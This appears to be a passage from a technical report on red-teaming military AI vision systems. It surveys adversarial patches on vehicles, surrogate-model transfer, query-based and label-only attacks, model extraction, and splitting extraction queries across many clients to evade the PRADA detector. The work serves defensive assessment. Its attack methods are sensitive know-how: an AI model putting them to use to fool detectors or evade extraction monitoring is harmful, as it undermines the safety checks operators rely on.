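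Wang and colleagues then made five changes to their attack on ARMOR, apparently one at a time, to see whether the 0.62 would hold. The results ranged from 0.66 down to 0.48. The strongest attack started its search from a random pattern instead of the patch that had beaten the undefended model. They point out that 0.48 is still much better than the other defences managed, but it is just below the usual threshold for reporting a car, while the result of the first attack was safely above it.

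Another of the changes shows how hard it is to predict which attack will be strongest. Wang and colleagues' original attack worked on the detector's raw score, but working on its confidence was more effective (0.57), contrary to what theory suggests. Detectors of this kind turn a raw score *z* into a confidence between 0 and 1 with the function 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ), which is almost flat at both ends. A small change in the raw score changes the confidence by a quarter as much at *z* = 0, but by only about 1/22,000 as much at *z* = 10. The gradient of the confidence therefore almost vanishes for the most confident detections, which in theory should make the raw score the better target.

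The comparison with rival defences did not fully test several of them, including the JPEG-based SHIELD, because the "defence-aware" patch used against them was designed for the fine-tuned detector without the defence. Those defences still did badly, with confidence between 0.14 and 0.30, and fully adaptive attacks might have lowered it further. Readers of any white-box assessment should check whether the team attacked the complete system or only the model inside it.

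Mathematical proof would avoid the problem of weak attacks because it covers every change within a stated limit, but it is still mostly impractical for object detectors. Wang and colleagues report that one certified method fails against multiple or large patches, while another must run the model thousands of times per frame and covers only small changes spread across the picture.

### Printed patches and real cars

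The last row of the table comes from paper patches on real car roofs. This attack was white-box only for the undefended detector, against which it worked even better in print than on the computer. Wang and colleagues never printed a patch designed for ARMOR, so nobody knows how well that defence would work in the street against an attacker who had studied it. Wang and colleagues also tested motion blur, using three palm-sized toy cars with pull-back motors because driving real cars fast in a small space was unsafe. The patch still reduced the undefended detector's confidence from 0.92 to 0.11.

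Du and colleagues had earlier filmed three cars, in sun and shade, with patches designed for the detector they were testing. On average, the patches reduced objectness to between 20% and 75% of its normal value. In the car park, a roof patch reduced it to 21% for a blue car in the shade but only to 75% for a white car in the sun, so full knowledge of the model didn't make the attack reliable. Woo and Lee print the same field results, so the two papers report only one field trial.

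The ranking of attacks also changed between digital and outdoor tests. In digital tests, strips placed on the ground around a car reduced objectness more than a patch on its roof did. In the side street, the roof patch was clearly better. Woo and Lee suggest that this is because a roof patch moves with the car and stays visible, while strips around it depend on exact placement. A team that relied on the digital results would have printed the less effective pattern for outdoor use.

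Woo and Lee's digital tests also show the importance of a control. Their roof patch reduced the detector's average precision from 56% to 6%, but a patch of random pixels reduced it to 20%. By that measure, almost three-quarters of the damage came from having any patch on the roof, and the rest came from knowing the model. Knowing the model accounted for a larger share of the drop in objectness, which the random patch reduced by 29% and the calculated one by 73%.

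Full-size tests remain small because they are expensive. *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (2026) describes covering a full-size Audi with printed camouflage and photographing it with six cameras arranged as on a self-driving car, with 150 samples for each paint scheme. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) used a projector and 3D-printed models 180 mm long, and produced too few pictures for a reliable precision score. *VFACamou* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on clothing that hides people from detectors, still describes physical camouflage as "highly challenging" under drone reconnaissance because the viewpoint and light keep changing.

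### RAND's attempt to hide a Jeep

*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), a RAND study for the US Department of Defense, is the fullest published assessment of these attacks from a military point of view. In its scenario, US forces (Blue) search for a valuable enemy (Red) asset using AI that analyses camera images, radar images and intercepted communications. Software combines the three, and humans review whatever it finds. Red needs the AI to miss the asset. Much of the analysis assumed the best case for the attacker, in which Red has white-box knowledge and can alter data digitally.

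Zhang and colleagues first measured how much Red's knowledge mattered. They trained a small network to sort tiny pictures into ten categories, which it did with 73% accuracy. A white-box attack with the fast gradient sign method reduced accuracy to 8%. An attacker who had neither the training data nor the architecture built a stand-in model and reduced accuracy to 18%. Attackers with partial knowledge got results in between.

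The gap of 10 percentage points is much smaller than the factor of 100 in the toy case, because many of the directions found with a stand-in model are right. The gap may also understate the value of full knowledge, since the one-step method doesn't use that knowledge fully. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the pictures were so alike that Red's stand-in may have resembled Blue's model unusually closely. Random guessing among ten categories would be right 10% of the time, so either attack would have left Blue with a nearly useless model.

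They then tested the attack outdoors, using a drone to film a Jeep driving through high desert, with and without printed patches, from heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). Red had complete knowledge of three detectors and used methods that made the patches printable and robust to changes in size. In digital tests, the patches reduced detection to almost nothing on all three. In the field, they sometimes disrupted detection, and at 100 feet the detectors identified the Jeep as two separate objects. Above roughly that height, the patches stopped working because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern.

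The field trial has weaknesses as a test of the patches. None of the detectors had learned a "Jeep" category, two were not designed for desert, and one often labelled the Jeep a building even without a patch. The study gives no success rate for the trial. The trial's height limit doesn't contradict Du's results, which came from cameras about 40 and 60 metres up, because a patch's effect depends on how many pixels it covers, and that varies with the lens, the resolution and the size of the patch as well as the height.

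From this, Zhang and colleagues argue that hiding from a distant surveillance aircraft might take patches the size of football fields, which rules out moving vehicles. They add that even if a patch worked in 99% of frames, Blue would still spot the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds. That figure is correct at 30 frames a second, but as they acknowledge in a footnote, it assumes that errors in different frames are unrelated. Consecutive frames show almost the same scene, so failures probably come in clusters. The vehicle might stay hidden for a minute and then be visible for a whole second. The argument about distance is stronger, though it applies much less to a ground vehicle like the imaginary one, whose camera comes within metres of anything beside the track.

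Simple attacks often worked as well as sophisticated ones. In a test of software that identifies speakers by voice, a calculated audio attack reduced accuracy from 82% to 70%, while adding static reduced it to 56% and slightly lowering the sampling rate reduced it to 32%. The calculated attack was at a disadvantage because Carlini and Wagner had designed it for models that transcribe speech. In radar images, simulated metal reflectors on vehicles reduced the detector's average precision from 57% to 32%, but retraining the detector on such images restored it to 56%. The researchers didn't test what Red could do after the retraining.

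The study concludes that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies. The researchers could not reproduce some published attacks and suspected that the reported results were cherry-picked. The conclusion is limited because the study left out decoys, which make the AI detect objects that aren't there, and attacks delivered through Blue's networks. The study recommends that Blue compare detections at several image sizes and from several sensors, but it didn't test this defense against an attacker who knew about it and had designed patterns to defeat it.

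### Whether an enemy would know so much

Critics of white-box testing say that it assumes access no enemy has. The National Academies regard strong cyber defence as the first line of defence against probably most attacks on military AI, and if it holds, the enemy never sees the weights. If it fails, the enemy may have better options than adversarial inputs. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) argues that an attacker with network access will often find it more practical to attack the software around a model than to calculate such inputs. Zhang and colleagues similarly argue that intruders in Blue's network could do more destructive things than alter pixels.

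But an enemy can get the weights without access to the network, for example by capturing a vehicle. In that case he can't reach the software on the rest of the fleet, and a pattern placed beside the track may be one of the few attacks left to him.

The more general reply is Kerckhoffs's principle, a 19th-century rule from cryptography that only the key should have to stay secret. Many people and machines share the design, so it will probably leak eventually, and it is slow to replace, while a key is small and quick to change. Xu and colleagues cite the view that security against white-box attacks is the property model developers should want.

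A model's weights are secret, like a key, but they behave more like the design. Every vehicle carries a copy, and one lost vehicle exposes them all. Zhang and colleagues tried two ways of giving Blue something closer to a key, and both had a cost:

- Blue could split its training data, train several models and keep some in reserve in case the enemy stole the one in use. With three models, each had only a third of the data. Under an attack by someone who knew none of them, their accuracy was 10–12%, compared with 18% for a single model trained on everything.
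- Blue could shuffle the pixels of every picture in a secret order before the model sees them. This made attacks much less effective, but it also reduced the model's ordinary accuracy by 20%.

They recommend protecting the weights and training data anyway, because an attacker without them must spend more time and money. They also say that Red gained only a minor advantage from knowing such details in their experiment, and that Blue should weigh that advantage against the cost of secrecy. This seems reasonable, because secrecy can make an attack more expensive, but a defence that depends on it is weak.

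The Jeep trial suggests that an attacker's level of access sometimes matters little. Red knew everything about the detectors and still failed above 100 feet because of the patch's size and the camera's height. Hiding the weights from Red would have made little difference at those heights.

Fast retraining may not protect a model whose old weights have been captured. RACER's developers can retrain for new terrain in a day, so a unit that loses a vehicle could have different weights by the next evening. But *ARMOR* reports that a patch designed for a detector's old weights still reduced its confidence from 0.96 to 0.36 after fine-tuning had changed them. A red team can test for this by designing an attack on last month's model and running it against today's.

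## Grey-box assessment with partial knowledge

An enemy who holds last month's weights, but not today's, has partial knowledge of the model. Most grey-box attackers have less than that. For the imaginary vehicle, partial knowledge could mean any of these:

- **A public base model.** The developers may have taken a model that anyone can download and fine-tuned it on their own recordings. The enemy has the base model but not the fine-tuned one.
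- **A known sensor.** The enemy may have bought the same camera.
- **A published training set.** The developers may have released some of their footage for other researchers to use.
- **An unknown defence.** The enemy may know the perception model well but not know about the lidar check.

In the first three cases, the enemy can't compute the gradient of the real model. He can instead compute the gradient of a similar model that he owns, called a surrogate, and hope that the resulting attack transfers, meaning that it also works on the real model.

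### How a surrogate attack works

A red team that attacks through a surrogate works in four steps:

1. It collects what it knows about the target, such as the architecture, the base model and the kind of training data.
2. It obtains or trains one or more surrogates that match those facts as closely as possible.
3. It computes an attack on the surrogates with the gradient methods of a white-box assessment.
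4. It tries the attack on the target.

MITRE's red team worked this way against a commercial face identification service. The team gathered public data resembling the service's, trained a surrogate model and used it to design a patch that would work from different views. The printed patch made the service report false identities that the team had chosen. The team had more than partial knowledge, though, because it also had an account with the service and queried the service to find out whose faces it could recognise.

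The simple detector from the white-box assessment shows how accurate a surrogate has to be. It has 10,000 weights of equal size, and an attacker who knows all their signs can lower an object's score by 1.0, from 0.5 to −0.5. If a surrogate has the right sign for 60% of the weights, 6,000 changes lower the score and 4,000 raise it, so the net shift is 2,000 × 0.0001 = 0.2. The score drops to 0.3, and the detector still reports an obstacle.

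In general, a surrogate that gets a share *p* of the signs right shifts the score by 2*p* − 1. Hiding this object requires getting more than 75% of the signs right. An attacker who can't get past 60% could instead make every change more than two and a half times as large, but would risk someone noticing.

### Why attacks transfer

In a real detector, the gradient takes the place of the fixed weights. If an attacker takes one small step of size *ε* in the direction given by the surrogate's gradient, the target's loss rises by roughly

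*ε* · *G* · (2*q* − 1)

Here *G* is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in the target's gradient, and *q* is the share of that sum in entries where the two gradients have the same sign. With full knowledge, *q* is 1. With an unrelated model, *q* is about 0.5, and the step achieves nothing on average. Transfer therefore depends on whether the two models react to small changes in the same way. They often do, because they learned the same task from similar pictures, and a shared architecture or inherited weights may make their reactions even more alike.

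Using several surrogates can help. In the toy example, suppose an attacker has 11 surrogates that each have 60% of the signs right, with independent errors. If he takes the majority vote on each sign, he gets about 75.3% right, just enough to hide the object. But if all 11 are wrong about the same 4,000 weights, the vote is no better than a single surrogate. This is a reason to prefer varied surrogates to many near-copies.

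Using several surrogates has some value even when they are fairly similar to one another. In *Random Spiking and Systematic Evaluation of Defenses Against Adversarial Examples*, Ge, Chau and colleagues (2020) trained 16 models of the same design for each of nine training schemes, most of which included a defence. For the transfer tests, they trained each model on a random half of the data. With changes to the input of the same size, attacks designed to fool eight of the models at once transferred to the others significantly more often than attacks designed on one. Transfer improved further when Ge and colleagues tested each attack on seven more models and kept it only if it fooled at least five.

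The rehearsal suits an enemy who may get only one attempt well, because it needs no queries to the real system. The success rate covers only the attacks that worked in the rehearsal, so it is a fair estimate for an attacker who needs one good pattern, but it overstates how often he could successfully alter an arbitrary picture.

### Transfer between object detectors

*AdvSerial* (2026) measures how well patches that hide pedestrians from one detector work on others. YOLO detectors find and label objects in a single pass, while Faster R-CNN first proposes regions and then classifies them. D-DETR uses a transformer, a network that relates all parts of the picture to each other.

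| Patch designed on | Detector attacked | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | YOLOv2 | 87% |
| D-DETR | YOLO detectors | 74–75% |
| YOLO detectors | D-DETR | 16–62% |
| YOLO detectors | Faster R-CNN | 4–30% |

Patches transferred best within the YOLO family. Patches from D-DETR worked much better on YOLO detectors than patches from YOLO detectors did on D-DETR. A red team that has tested transfer in only one direction therefore can't assume the other is equally hard.

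*SwitchPatch* (2025) reports a similar pattern in one test. An attack designed on YOLOv3 succeeded 50% of the time on YOLOv5 but only 26% of the time on EfficientDet, a detector from another family. But *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports strong transfer between YOLO detectors and Faster R-CNN in both directions. Its attack also generally worked better on one set of test images than on another. So a detector isn't reliably protected by having a different architecture from the model the attack was designed on, and a low success rate may only mean that the attack wasn't built to transfer.

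A vehicle's software for tracking objects from frame to frame may also have its own weaknesses. In *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026), attacks on trackers transferred well when the surrogate and the target descended from the same architecture. Against trackers with a memory of earlier frames, the most damaging attacks were built on surrogates with a comparable memory. The transfer tests altered three frames, while the paper's main white-box attacks altered one, so a direct comparison would understate the value of full knowledge.

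*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) is a much larger study, though its detectors are for spotting faked images, not vehicles. It tested each attack on 3,540 combinations of surrogate and target, pairing each of 60 detectors with every other one. Attacks transferred better when the two detectors shared training data or a backbone, the large pretrained part of a network. Having exactly the same backbone mattered most for one attack method, while having the same pretraining and training data mattered most for another. A defender therefore can't learn which details are most important to keep secret by testing a single attack.

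The study also warns that a low success rate from one surrogate, or a low average over many, can hide a weakness that a different surrogate would expose. It would make sense for a red team to report both the average and the best result. The average is closer to what an attacker with no queries would get, since he doesn't know which surrogate will do best, and the best result is closer to the defender's worst case.

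### When the base model is public

Fine-tuning a public model is cheaper than training one from scratch, but the enemy can use the same public model as a surrogate closely related to the target. In the *ARMOR* tests, an adversarial patch designed for the base detector still worked on the fine-tuned version.

*With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) examines how much knowing the target's base model, or backbone, helps an attacker compared with knowing other facts about the target. The experiments, which also appear in the thesis *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025), covered 352 classifiers fine-tuned from 21 families of public backbones, with four tuning methods and four datasets. Each classifier served as the target in turn, and others built on the same backbone served as surrogates. Having the backbone's weights helped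 about as much as having all the other facts about the target together. Attacks computed on the backbone itself generally did better than attacks from surrogates built with limited knowledge of the fine-tuning.

If this result holds for detectors on vehicles, developers who use a well-known base model gain little by keeping only their fine-tuning recipe secret. The result comes from digital attacks on image classifiers, so it still needs to be tested on a military system.

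The attacker may not need to know what the fine-tuned model does. *On the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Transfer Learning in Remote Sensing* (2025) describes an attack on models that interpret aerial and satellite images. The attacker has only the public model and no details of the new task, so he has no label to attack. Instead, he looks for a change to the image that drives the public model's internal values as high as possible. The fine-tuned model keeps some of the public model's weights, so the change can disturb it too.

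The attack's success depends partly on how much the developers alter the base model. *SW-ProxyCE* (2026) used a public model of brain recordings to attack private models built on it, without querying them. For some private models, the developers had trained only a final layer and left the public part unchanged, while for others they had retrained the whole model. Retraining the whole model weakened the attack but didn't stop it. At a medium attack strength, average accuracy (balanced across categories) was 26% for the models with only a new final layer and 49% for the fully retrained ones. Doubling the attack strength reduced these to 22% and 43%.

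Developers can also train a model specifically to resist an attacker who has the public base model. *TransferBreaker* (2026), which deals with speech recognition, computes attacks on the base model and includes them in the private model's training. Against attacks from the base model, this worked substantially better than computing the training attacks in the standard way. The paper calls the approach optimal, but only against an attacker who computes attacks on that base model. A red team should also try surrogates it has fine-tuned itself, because an enemy with some similar footage could do the same.

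### Inferring the model's family from its answers

An enemy who doesn't know which base model the developers chose may be able to work it out. In *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks*, Oh and colleagues (2017) showed this with 19 public image classifiers from five families. They gave the classifiers ordinary photographs, recorded the scores for every label and trained a second model to recognise the family from the scores. With 100 photographs, the second model identified the family of an unseen classifier 90.4% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

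They then measured how much the family was worth to an attacker. Without any attack, the classifiers got roughly 30% of the pictures wrong.

| What the attacker knew | Pictures misclassified |
|---|---|
| Not the family, so he used surrogates from all five | 82.2% |
| The family, inferred from 100 queries | 85.7% |
| The family, given to him | 86.2% |
| The whole model | 100% |

Knowing the family raised the average error rate by 4 percentage points, and knowing the rest raised it by almost 14 more. Inferring the family worked nearly as well as being told it. The effect varied widely by family. For ResNet targets, surrogates from the right family raised the error rate from 75% to 87%. For SqueezeNet targets, they lowered it from 70% to 64%, perhaps because there were only two SqueezeNets, which left a single surrogate for each. Correct information can weaken an attack if it leads the attacker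 to replace a varied set of surrogates with a single one.

The inference also depends on how much of the output the attacker sees. In a separate experiment on small networks that read handwritten digits, Oh and colleagues tried to infer 12 properties, such as the number of layers. Guessing would have been right 34.9% of the time on average. With 100 queries, they were right 73.4% of the time when they saw scores, but only 39.5% when they saw just the winning label. Showing only labels doesn't fully protect a network, though, because when they designed a picture to reveal one property, they were right 52.7% of the time from that picture's winning label alone. The designed pictures looked unnatural, which would make them easier for a defender to spot.

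Kalin, Ciolino and colleagues (2020), in *Black Box to White Box*, got similar results with a simpler method. They could tell seven public architectures apart almost perfectly on most sets of pictures, and could identify which of five datasets developers had used to fine-tune a model. All the models came from public libraries, and the method used the full list of 1,000 scores to identify architectures. They acknowledge that if an architecture has been modified, the method may only find its closest known relative. That could still help an attacker choose a surrogate.

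Another limitation of the digit experiment was that the reference networks were trained on the same data as the target. An outsider would rarely have that data, and *DREAM* (2023) proposes a way to infer the properties using reference models trained on a different kind of data. These methods don't help an enemy who can only watch the vehicle drive.

### The Kaspersky exercise

A grey-box malware exercise in MITRE's ATLAS catalogue concerns how much an attacker gains by knowing the form in which data reaches the model, a question that also applies to a vehicle. Kaspersky, an antivirus company, described the exercise in *How to confuse antimalware neural networks* (2021). The exercise considered a product that summarises each file on the user's computer as a list of features, such as the sizes of its sections, and sends the list to a neural network on the company's servers. A customer can't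 see the network but can take the software apart to learn which features it computes. The equivalent for the vehicle would be knowing the camera and the preprocessing but not the perception model.

Kaspersky's researchers first attacked the network with full knowledge of it and got about 89% of the malicious files past it. For the grey-box attack, they collected files that weren't in the original training data, computed their features and labelled them by scanning them. They trained surrogates with different numbers and sizes of layers, attacked those, and tried the results on the original network. These attacks did about as well as the white-box ones, and sometimes better, but needed more steps.

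Extra knowledge can't make an attacker weaker, so the white-box search must have missed a stronger attack, and the 89% was not the worst an attacker could do.

Kaspersky's researchers succeeded by knowing the features and being able to get a label for any file they chose. MITRE's summary of the lesson, "feature knowledge is enough", leaves out the labels. Kaspersky didn't test an attacker who lacked the features, so the exercise doesn't measure how much knowing them helped. The researchers also attacked a network "similar to" the one in the product, and the product has other layers of detection. An enemy who knows the vehicle's camera but can't get labels from its perception software is in a weaker position than the researchers were.

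### Releasing facts one at a time

In a grey-box assessment, the organisers can give the red team one fact at a time and measure the damage after each. The defender can then see which secrets are worth keeping. *Fragile Reconstruction* (2026) does something similar for detectors of AI-generated images. It varies the attacker's knowledge of the training data and of the detection method separately, then tests an attacker who knows neither. The detectors remained highly vulnerable throughout, so keeping those two facts secret gave them little protection.

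The estimated effect of giving a red team a fact about the system depends on what the team already knows. Suppose the imaginary vehicle averages 17.5 km/h against a team that knows neither the architecture nor the training footage, 17 km/h against one that knows either fact alone, and 15 km/h against one that knows both. Revealing the architecture then appears to slow the vehicle by 0.5 km/h if the team learns it first and by 2 km/h if the team learns it second. Averaging over the two orders gives 1.25 km/h for each fact, which is a fairer estimate, but the more practical conclusion is that keeping either fact secret prevents most of the slowdown.

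Running a full field trial for every combination of facts would be impractical. The organisers could test all the combinations on recorded footage and only a few in the field, such as those an enemy is most likely to have.

A team that has seen the architecture can't return to working without that knowledge, so testing each order of releasing information requires a different team. Some of a team's improvement after learning a new fact may also come from practice. Comparing it with a second team that works for the same time without new information would show how much.

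A fact that doesn't improve the red team's attack in such a test could still help an enemy, because the red team may have used it badly or chosen an attack for which it doesn't matter. A large improvement is stronger evidence that the fact matters, and the defender can then ask whether he can realistically keep it secret. If anyone can buy the camera, he can't, so its value to the enemy is a reason to change the system.

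### Grey-box tests with nothing in common

Because researchers disagree over the term "grey box", two attackers with that name in experiments may have quite different knowledge. Ramirez, Kim and colleagues (2021) give their grey-box attacker almost complete knowledge in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence*. Ge and colleagues avoid the term and call their attacker "translucent-box".

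| Attacker | Has | Lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ramirez and colleagues | Architecture, weights, training data | The defence |
| Ge and colleagues | Architecture, training method, type of training data, the defence | Weights |
| Kaspersky | Input features, a label for any file | Architecture, weights, original training data |
| *On the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Transfer Learning in Remote Sensing* | The public base model | Details of the fine-tuning and the task |

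The last two attackers are both called "grey box", but they know none of the same facts. The first two are close to opposites, and a defence's success against each would mean something different. A defence that stops only Ramirez's attacker may depend on the enemy not knowing about it. If a defence stops Ge's attacker but not one who has the weights, Ge and colleagues point out that the extra protection must come from randomness in training, which makes each trained model slightly different.

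## Black-box assessment by queries

A black-box attacker starts with none of the facts a grey-box attacker has, but can query the model and use its answers to estimate the gradient, find where the label changes, or build a copy of the model.

### Estimating the gradient from scores

If each query returns the score, an attacker can learn every weight of the simple detector with 10,000 weights. He submits the picture of the object once, then submits it again for each input, with only that input raised by 0.01. If the score rises by 0.0001, that input's weight is +0.01, and if the score falls by the same amount, the weight is −0.01. After 10,001 queries, he knows as much as a white-box attacker.

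At 30 queries a second, this takes under six minutes. If each query is a ten-minute vehicle run, it takes about 69 days of nonstop driving. The attacker could stop halfway, because 5,001 changes in the right direction are enough to push the score from 0.5 to just below zero. That would still take 35 days.

Attacks on real image models use the same idea, known as finite differences. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, give the usual version. Let *M*(*x*) be the margin, meaning the score of the winning label minus the score of the runner-up. The attacker adds small random patterns *u*₁ to *u*ₙ to the picture *x* and computes

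estimated gradient = (1/*n*) · Σ [(*M*(*x* + *μuᵢ*) − *M*(*x*)) / *μ*] · *uᵢ*

where *μ* is a small step size. Patterns that raise the margin a lot get a large weight in the average, and patterns that lower it count in reverse. The attacker then moves the picture in the opposite direction to the estimate, which shrinks the margin, and starts again. An estimate from 50 patterns costs 51 queries.

Random search needs no gradient estimate. The attacker tries a random change and keeps it if the margin shrinks. Each try takes one query. Square Attack, one of the most efficient methods, makes these changes in square patches of the image.

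Both methods depend on the attacker seeing small differences in the scores. If the simple detector rounded its score to two decimal places, a shift of 0.0001 would usually be invisible, and the attacker would have to change many inputs at once.

### How many queries real models take

Attackers need far fewer queries than a picture has input values. A picture from ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, has about 150,000 input values in the usual format. With no defence in place, Javeri and colleagues' Square Attack fooled ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on 99.5% of pictures within 1,000 queries. The successful attacks took 134 queries on average and changed no pixel by more than 5% of its range.

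One reason is that a single query can test a change to a whole block of pixels. Another is that a partial gradient is often enough. Getting the gradient's signs right for the most influential 20–30% of inputs can give a success rate above 70%, according to *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

The number of queries an attack needs varies widely between images. In *Opportunistic Target Selection*, Tariolle and Yger (2026) ran Square Attack on ResNet-50 with a tighter limit on pixel changes (about 3%) and up to 15,000 queries. The median was 366 queries, but the mean was 1,453 because a few images needed far more than the rest.

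They also attacked two models that had been trained on adversarial examples. Square Attack succeeded on 56–70% of pictures, and a simpler method called SimBA succeeded on 22–28%. For most pictures, attacks on the larger model either succeeded within 100 queries or used the entire budget and failed. Extra queries therefore helped the attacker little, which suggests that this kind of training may protect a model better than a limit on queries.

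### When only labels come back

If the model returns only its top label, most small changes to the input do not change it. The label changes only when the input crosses the decision boundary between two labels, so the attacker has to search near that boundary.

Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, describe a common way to attack a model using only the labels it returns. The attacker picks a direction, which is a pattern of changes to the pixels, and looks for the strength at which the label changes. If the label is right at strength 0 and wrong at strength 1, the attacker tries 0.5, then 0.25 or 0.75, and after seven queries knows the strength to within 0.01. The attacker then alters the direction slightly and tries it at the same strength. If the label is still wrong, the boundary is at least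 as close in the new direction, and if the label is right, the boundary is farther away.

Each of these comparisons takes one query and shows which direction is better, but not by how much. SignOpt, an attack of this type, typically compares 200 directions before taking a step.

Liu and colleagues save queries by choosing a good starting direction. They base it on the picture's mix of coarse and fine detail and on general knowledge of what image models are sensitive to, so this step adds almost no overhead. They then adjust groups of neighbouring pixels together. The table gives the share of 200 ImageNet pictures on which each method fooled ResNet-50, again with a 5% limit on pixel changes.

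| Queries allowed | HopSkipJump (2020) | ADBA, the strongest rival | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 22.5% | 55% |
| 100 | 15% | 49.5% | 66% |
| 200 | 17.5% | 71% | 75% |
| 1,000 | 20.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% |
| 3,000 | 23% | 99% | 100% |

With 1,000 queries, the new attack does almost as well without scores as Square Attack does with them, although the two results come from separate experiments. Hiding the scores now seems to protect an image classifier much less than it once did. Liu and colleagues also attacked commercial image-labelling services from Google, Tencent, Baidu and Imagga, and needed about 10–20 queries per successful attack.

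All of these attacks edited stored pictures. An attacker who has to put an object beside a track will probably need more queries to get the same effect, or fail.

### Copying the model

A query attack has to start again for each new picture. In model extraction, the attacker uses queries to build a copy of the model, which he can then use in private as a surrogate without querying the target again.

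Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed that this worked against online services. Their simplest target was logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of *d* inputs into a confidence value. The model has *d* weights and a constant, and each query gives one equation, so *d* + 1 queries are usually enough to solve for them all, the same count as the 10,001 queries above. They trained models in their own accounts to stand in for a victim's, then copied one on Amazon's service with 650 queries in 70 seconds and another, a decision tree, on BigML's with 4,013 queries in 35 minutes. When a service returned only labels, extraction took up to 100 times as many queries.

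An attacker cannot expect to solve for the weights of a large neural network this way, so he trains his own network on the answers and settles for a copy that behaves similarly. How closely the copy matches the original depends on the number of queries and on how well the chosen inputs cover what the model can do. Tramèr and colleagues measured agreement between copy and original on two sets of inputs, one resembling the training data and one drawn at random from all inputs the model accepts. The distinction matters to a red team because a copy can label ordinary hillsides correctly and still react differently from the original to an odd printed pattern, which is the case the attacker cares about.

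### What a query is on a battlefield

Tramèr and colleagues also distinguish direct queries, in which the attacker supplies the model's input, from indirect ones, in which he supplies something that other software converts first. A query to the imaginary vehicle is usually indirect at both ends, because the camera and preprocessing come before the model and the planner comes after it. An attacker might get such queries in any of these ways:

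| | Captured vehicle | Commercial twin on a bench | Encounters in the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes in | Staged scenes, or pictures if he can reach the software | Staged scenes | Objects near the route |
| What comes out | Behaviour, or labels if he can reach the software | Whatever the product displays | Changes in speed or path |
| Likely pace | Up to many a second | Seconds or minutes each | A few a day |
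| Could the defender notice? | Not once it is cut off from the network | No | Yes |
| Main doubt | Does the fleet still use this model? | Does the twin behave like the military system? | Did the object cause the reaction? |

A commercial twin is a civilian product that shares parts or software with the target, or at least does the same job. *FlyTrap* (2025) describes tests on three consumer drones, bought for the purpose, that use a camera to follow a subject. The attack tries to draw the drone closer. One drone's remote control displays a box around whatever the drone is tracking, so a tester can watch the model's output directly. A military drone with a different tracker might react differently.

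Other products hide most of what the model does. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested published sign-hiding attacks on four commercial car models. They did not adapt the attacks by querying the cars, and 28 of the 30 combinations they tried had no effect. One likely reason is that once a car detects a sign, it stores the detection and keeps displaying the sign until it has driven past.

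This memory would also hinder an attacker who did use queries. Suppose the car has ten chances to detect a sign, and a sticker lowers the detection rate from 100% to 50% each time. If the chances are independent, the car still displays the sign 99.9% of the time, so the attacker sees no change and may discard a sticker that was effective against the detector. But the memory helps an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there, because a single false detection is enough.

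Wang, Xie and colleagues report that nobody yet has a generally effective way to reverse-engineer commercial sign-recognition systems. This makes an assumption in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models* (2017) look doubtful. That study of stickers on road signs justified its white-box setting partly on the grounds that an attacker could closely approximate a vehicle's model through extraction.

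Repeated encounters in the field are the slowest way to query a system, and the results are noisy. Suppose the imaginary vehicle's average speed varies between identical runs with a standard deviation of 1 km/h. If a difference counts as detectable when it is twice its standard error, an attacker needs about two runs with an object and two without to detect that the object slows the vehicle by 2 km/h. Detecting an effect of 0.2 km/h takes about 200 of each, or almost three days of continuous driving. Gradient estimation relies on measuring many effects this small, so it is nearly useless here.

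An attacker can do better by varying fewer things. *Simple Physical Adversarial Examples against End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (2019) describes a simulation in which researchers varied the position and angle of black lines painted on a road and recorded the steering. With ten positions and six angles, an attacker could try every combination in 60 runs, or ten hours at ten minutes each. This search would find only attacks of that simple kind. An enemy on a hillside also can't read the steering angle as researchers can in a simulator.

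Some queries in the field may also be riskier for the attacker than others. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) deals with services such as content moderation, where some answers trigger a review or a penalty. It proposes searches that use fewer of these risky queries, even if they need more of the safer ones. An object that the vehicle drives past poses little risk to the enemy, but one that makes it stop and send a picture to the operator could expose the enemy. Fifty queries of the first kind may be easier to make than one of the second.

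### Extraction spread over many clients

Query attacks are a more obvious risk to software at headquarters, where many users may reach the same model over a network. Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) consider models in military command-and-control systems and critical infrastructure such as energy grids in *AI Model Extraction Attacks*, which they presented at a military communications conference in May 2026. Most of them work for the German branch of the defence company Thales.

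They test an assumption common in defences against extraction, that an attacker uses a single identity. These defences judge each client, such as a user account or network address, separately. PRADA, the defence they tested, examines the spacing of a client's queries and raises an alarm if it doesn't look like normal use. In their tests, PRADA began this check only after a client had sent 50 queries, and the attack used 2,500 in total. The table shows PRADA's precision and recall in flagging the attack's queries, and their combined score, F1.

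| Situation | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One client | 100% | 46.2% | 63.2% |
| 400 clients, judged separately | None flagged correctly | 0% | 0% |
| 400 clients, judged together | 100% | 83.1% | 90.8% |
| Judged together, with 99% harmless traffic mixed in | 1.0% | 99.3% | 2.0% |

When the attackers split their queries among 400 clients, each client sent only about six, so PRADA never started checking. Judging all the clients together solved this problem until the attackers hid their queries among harmless ones.

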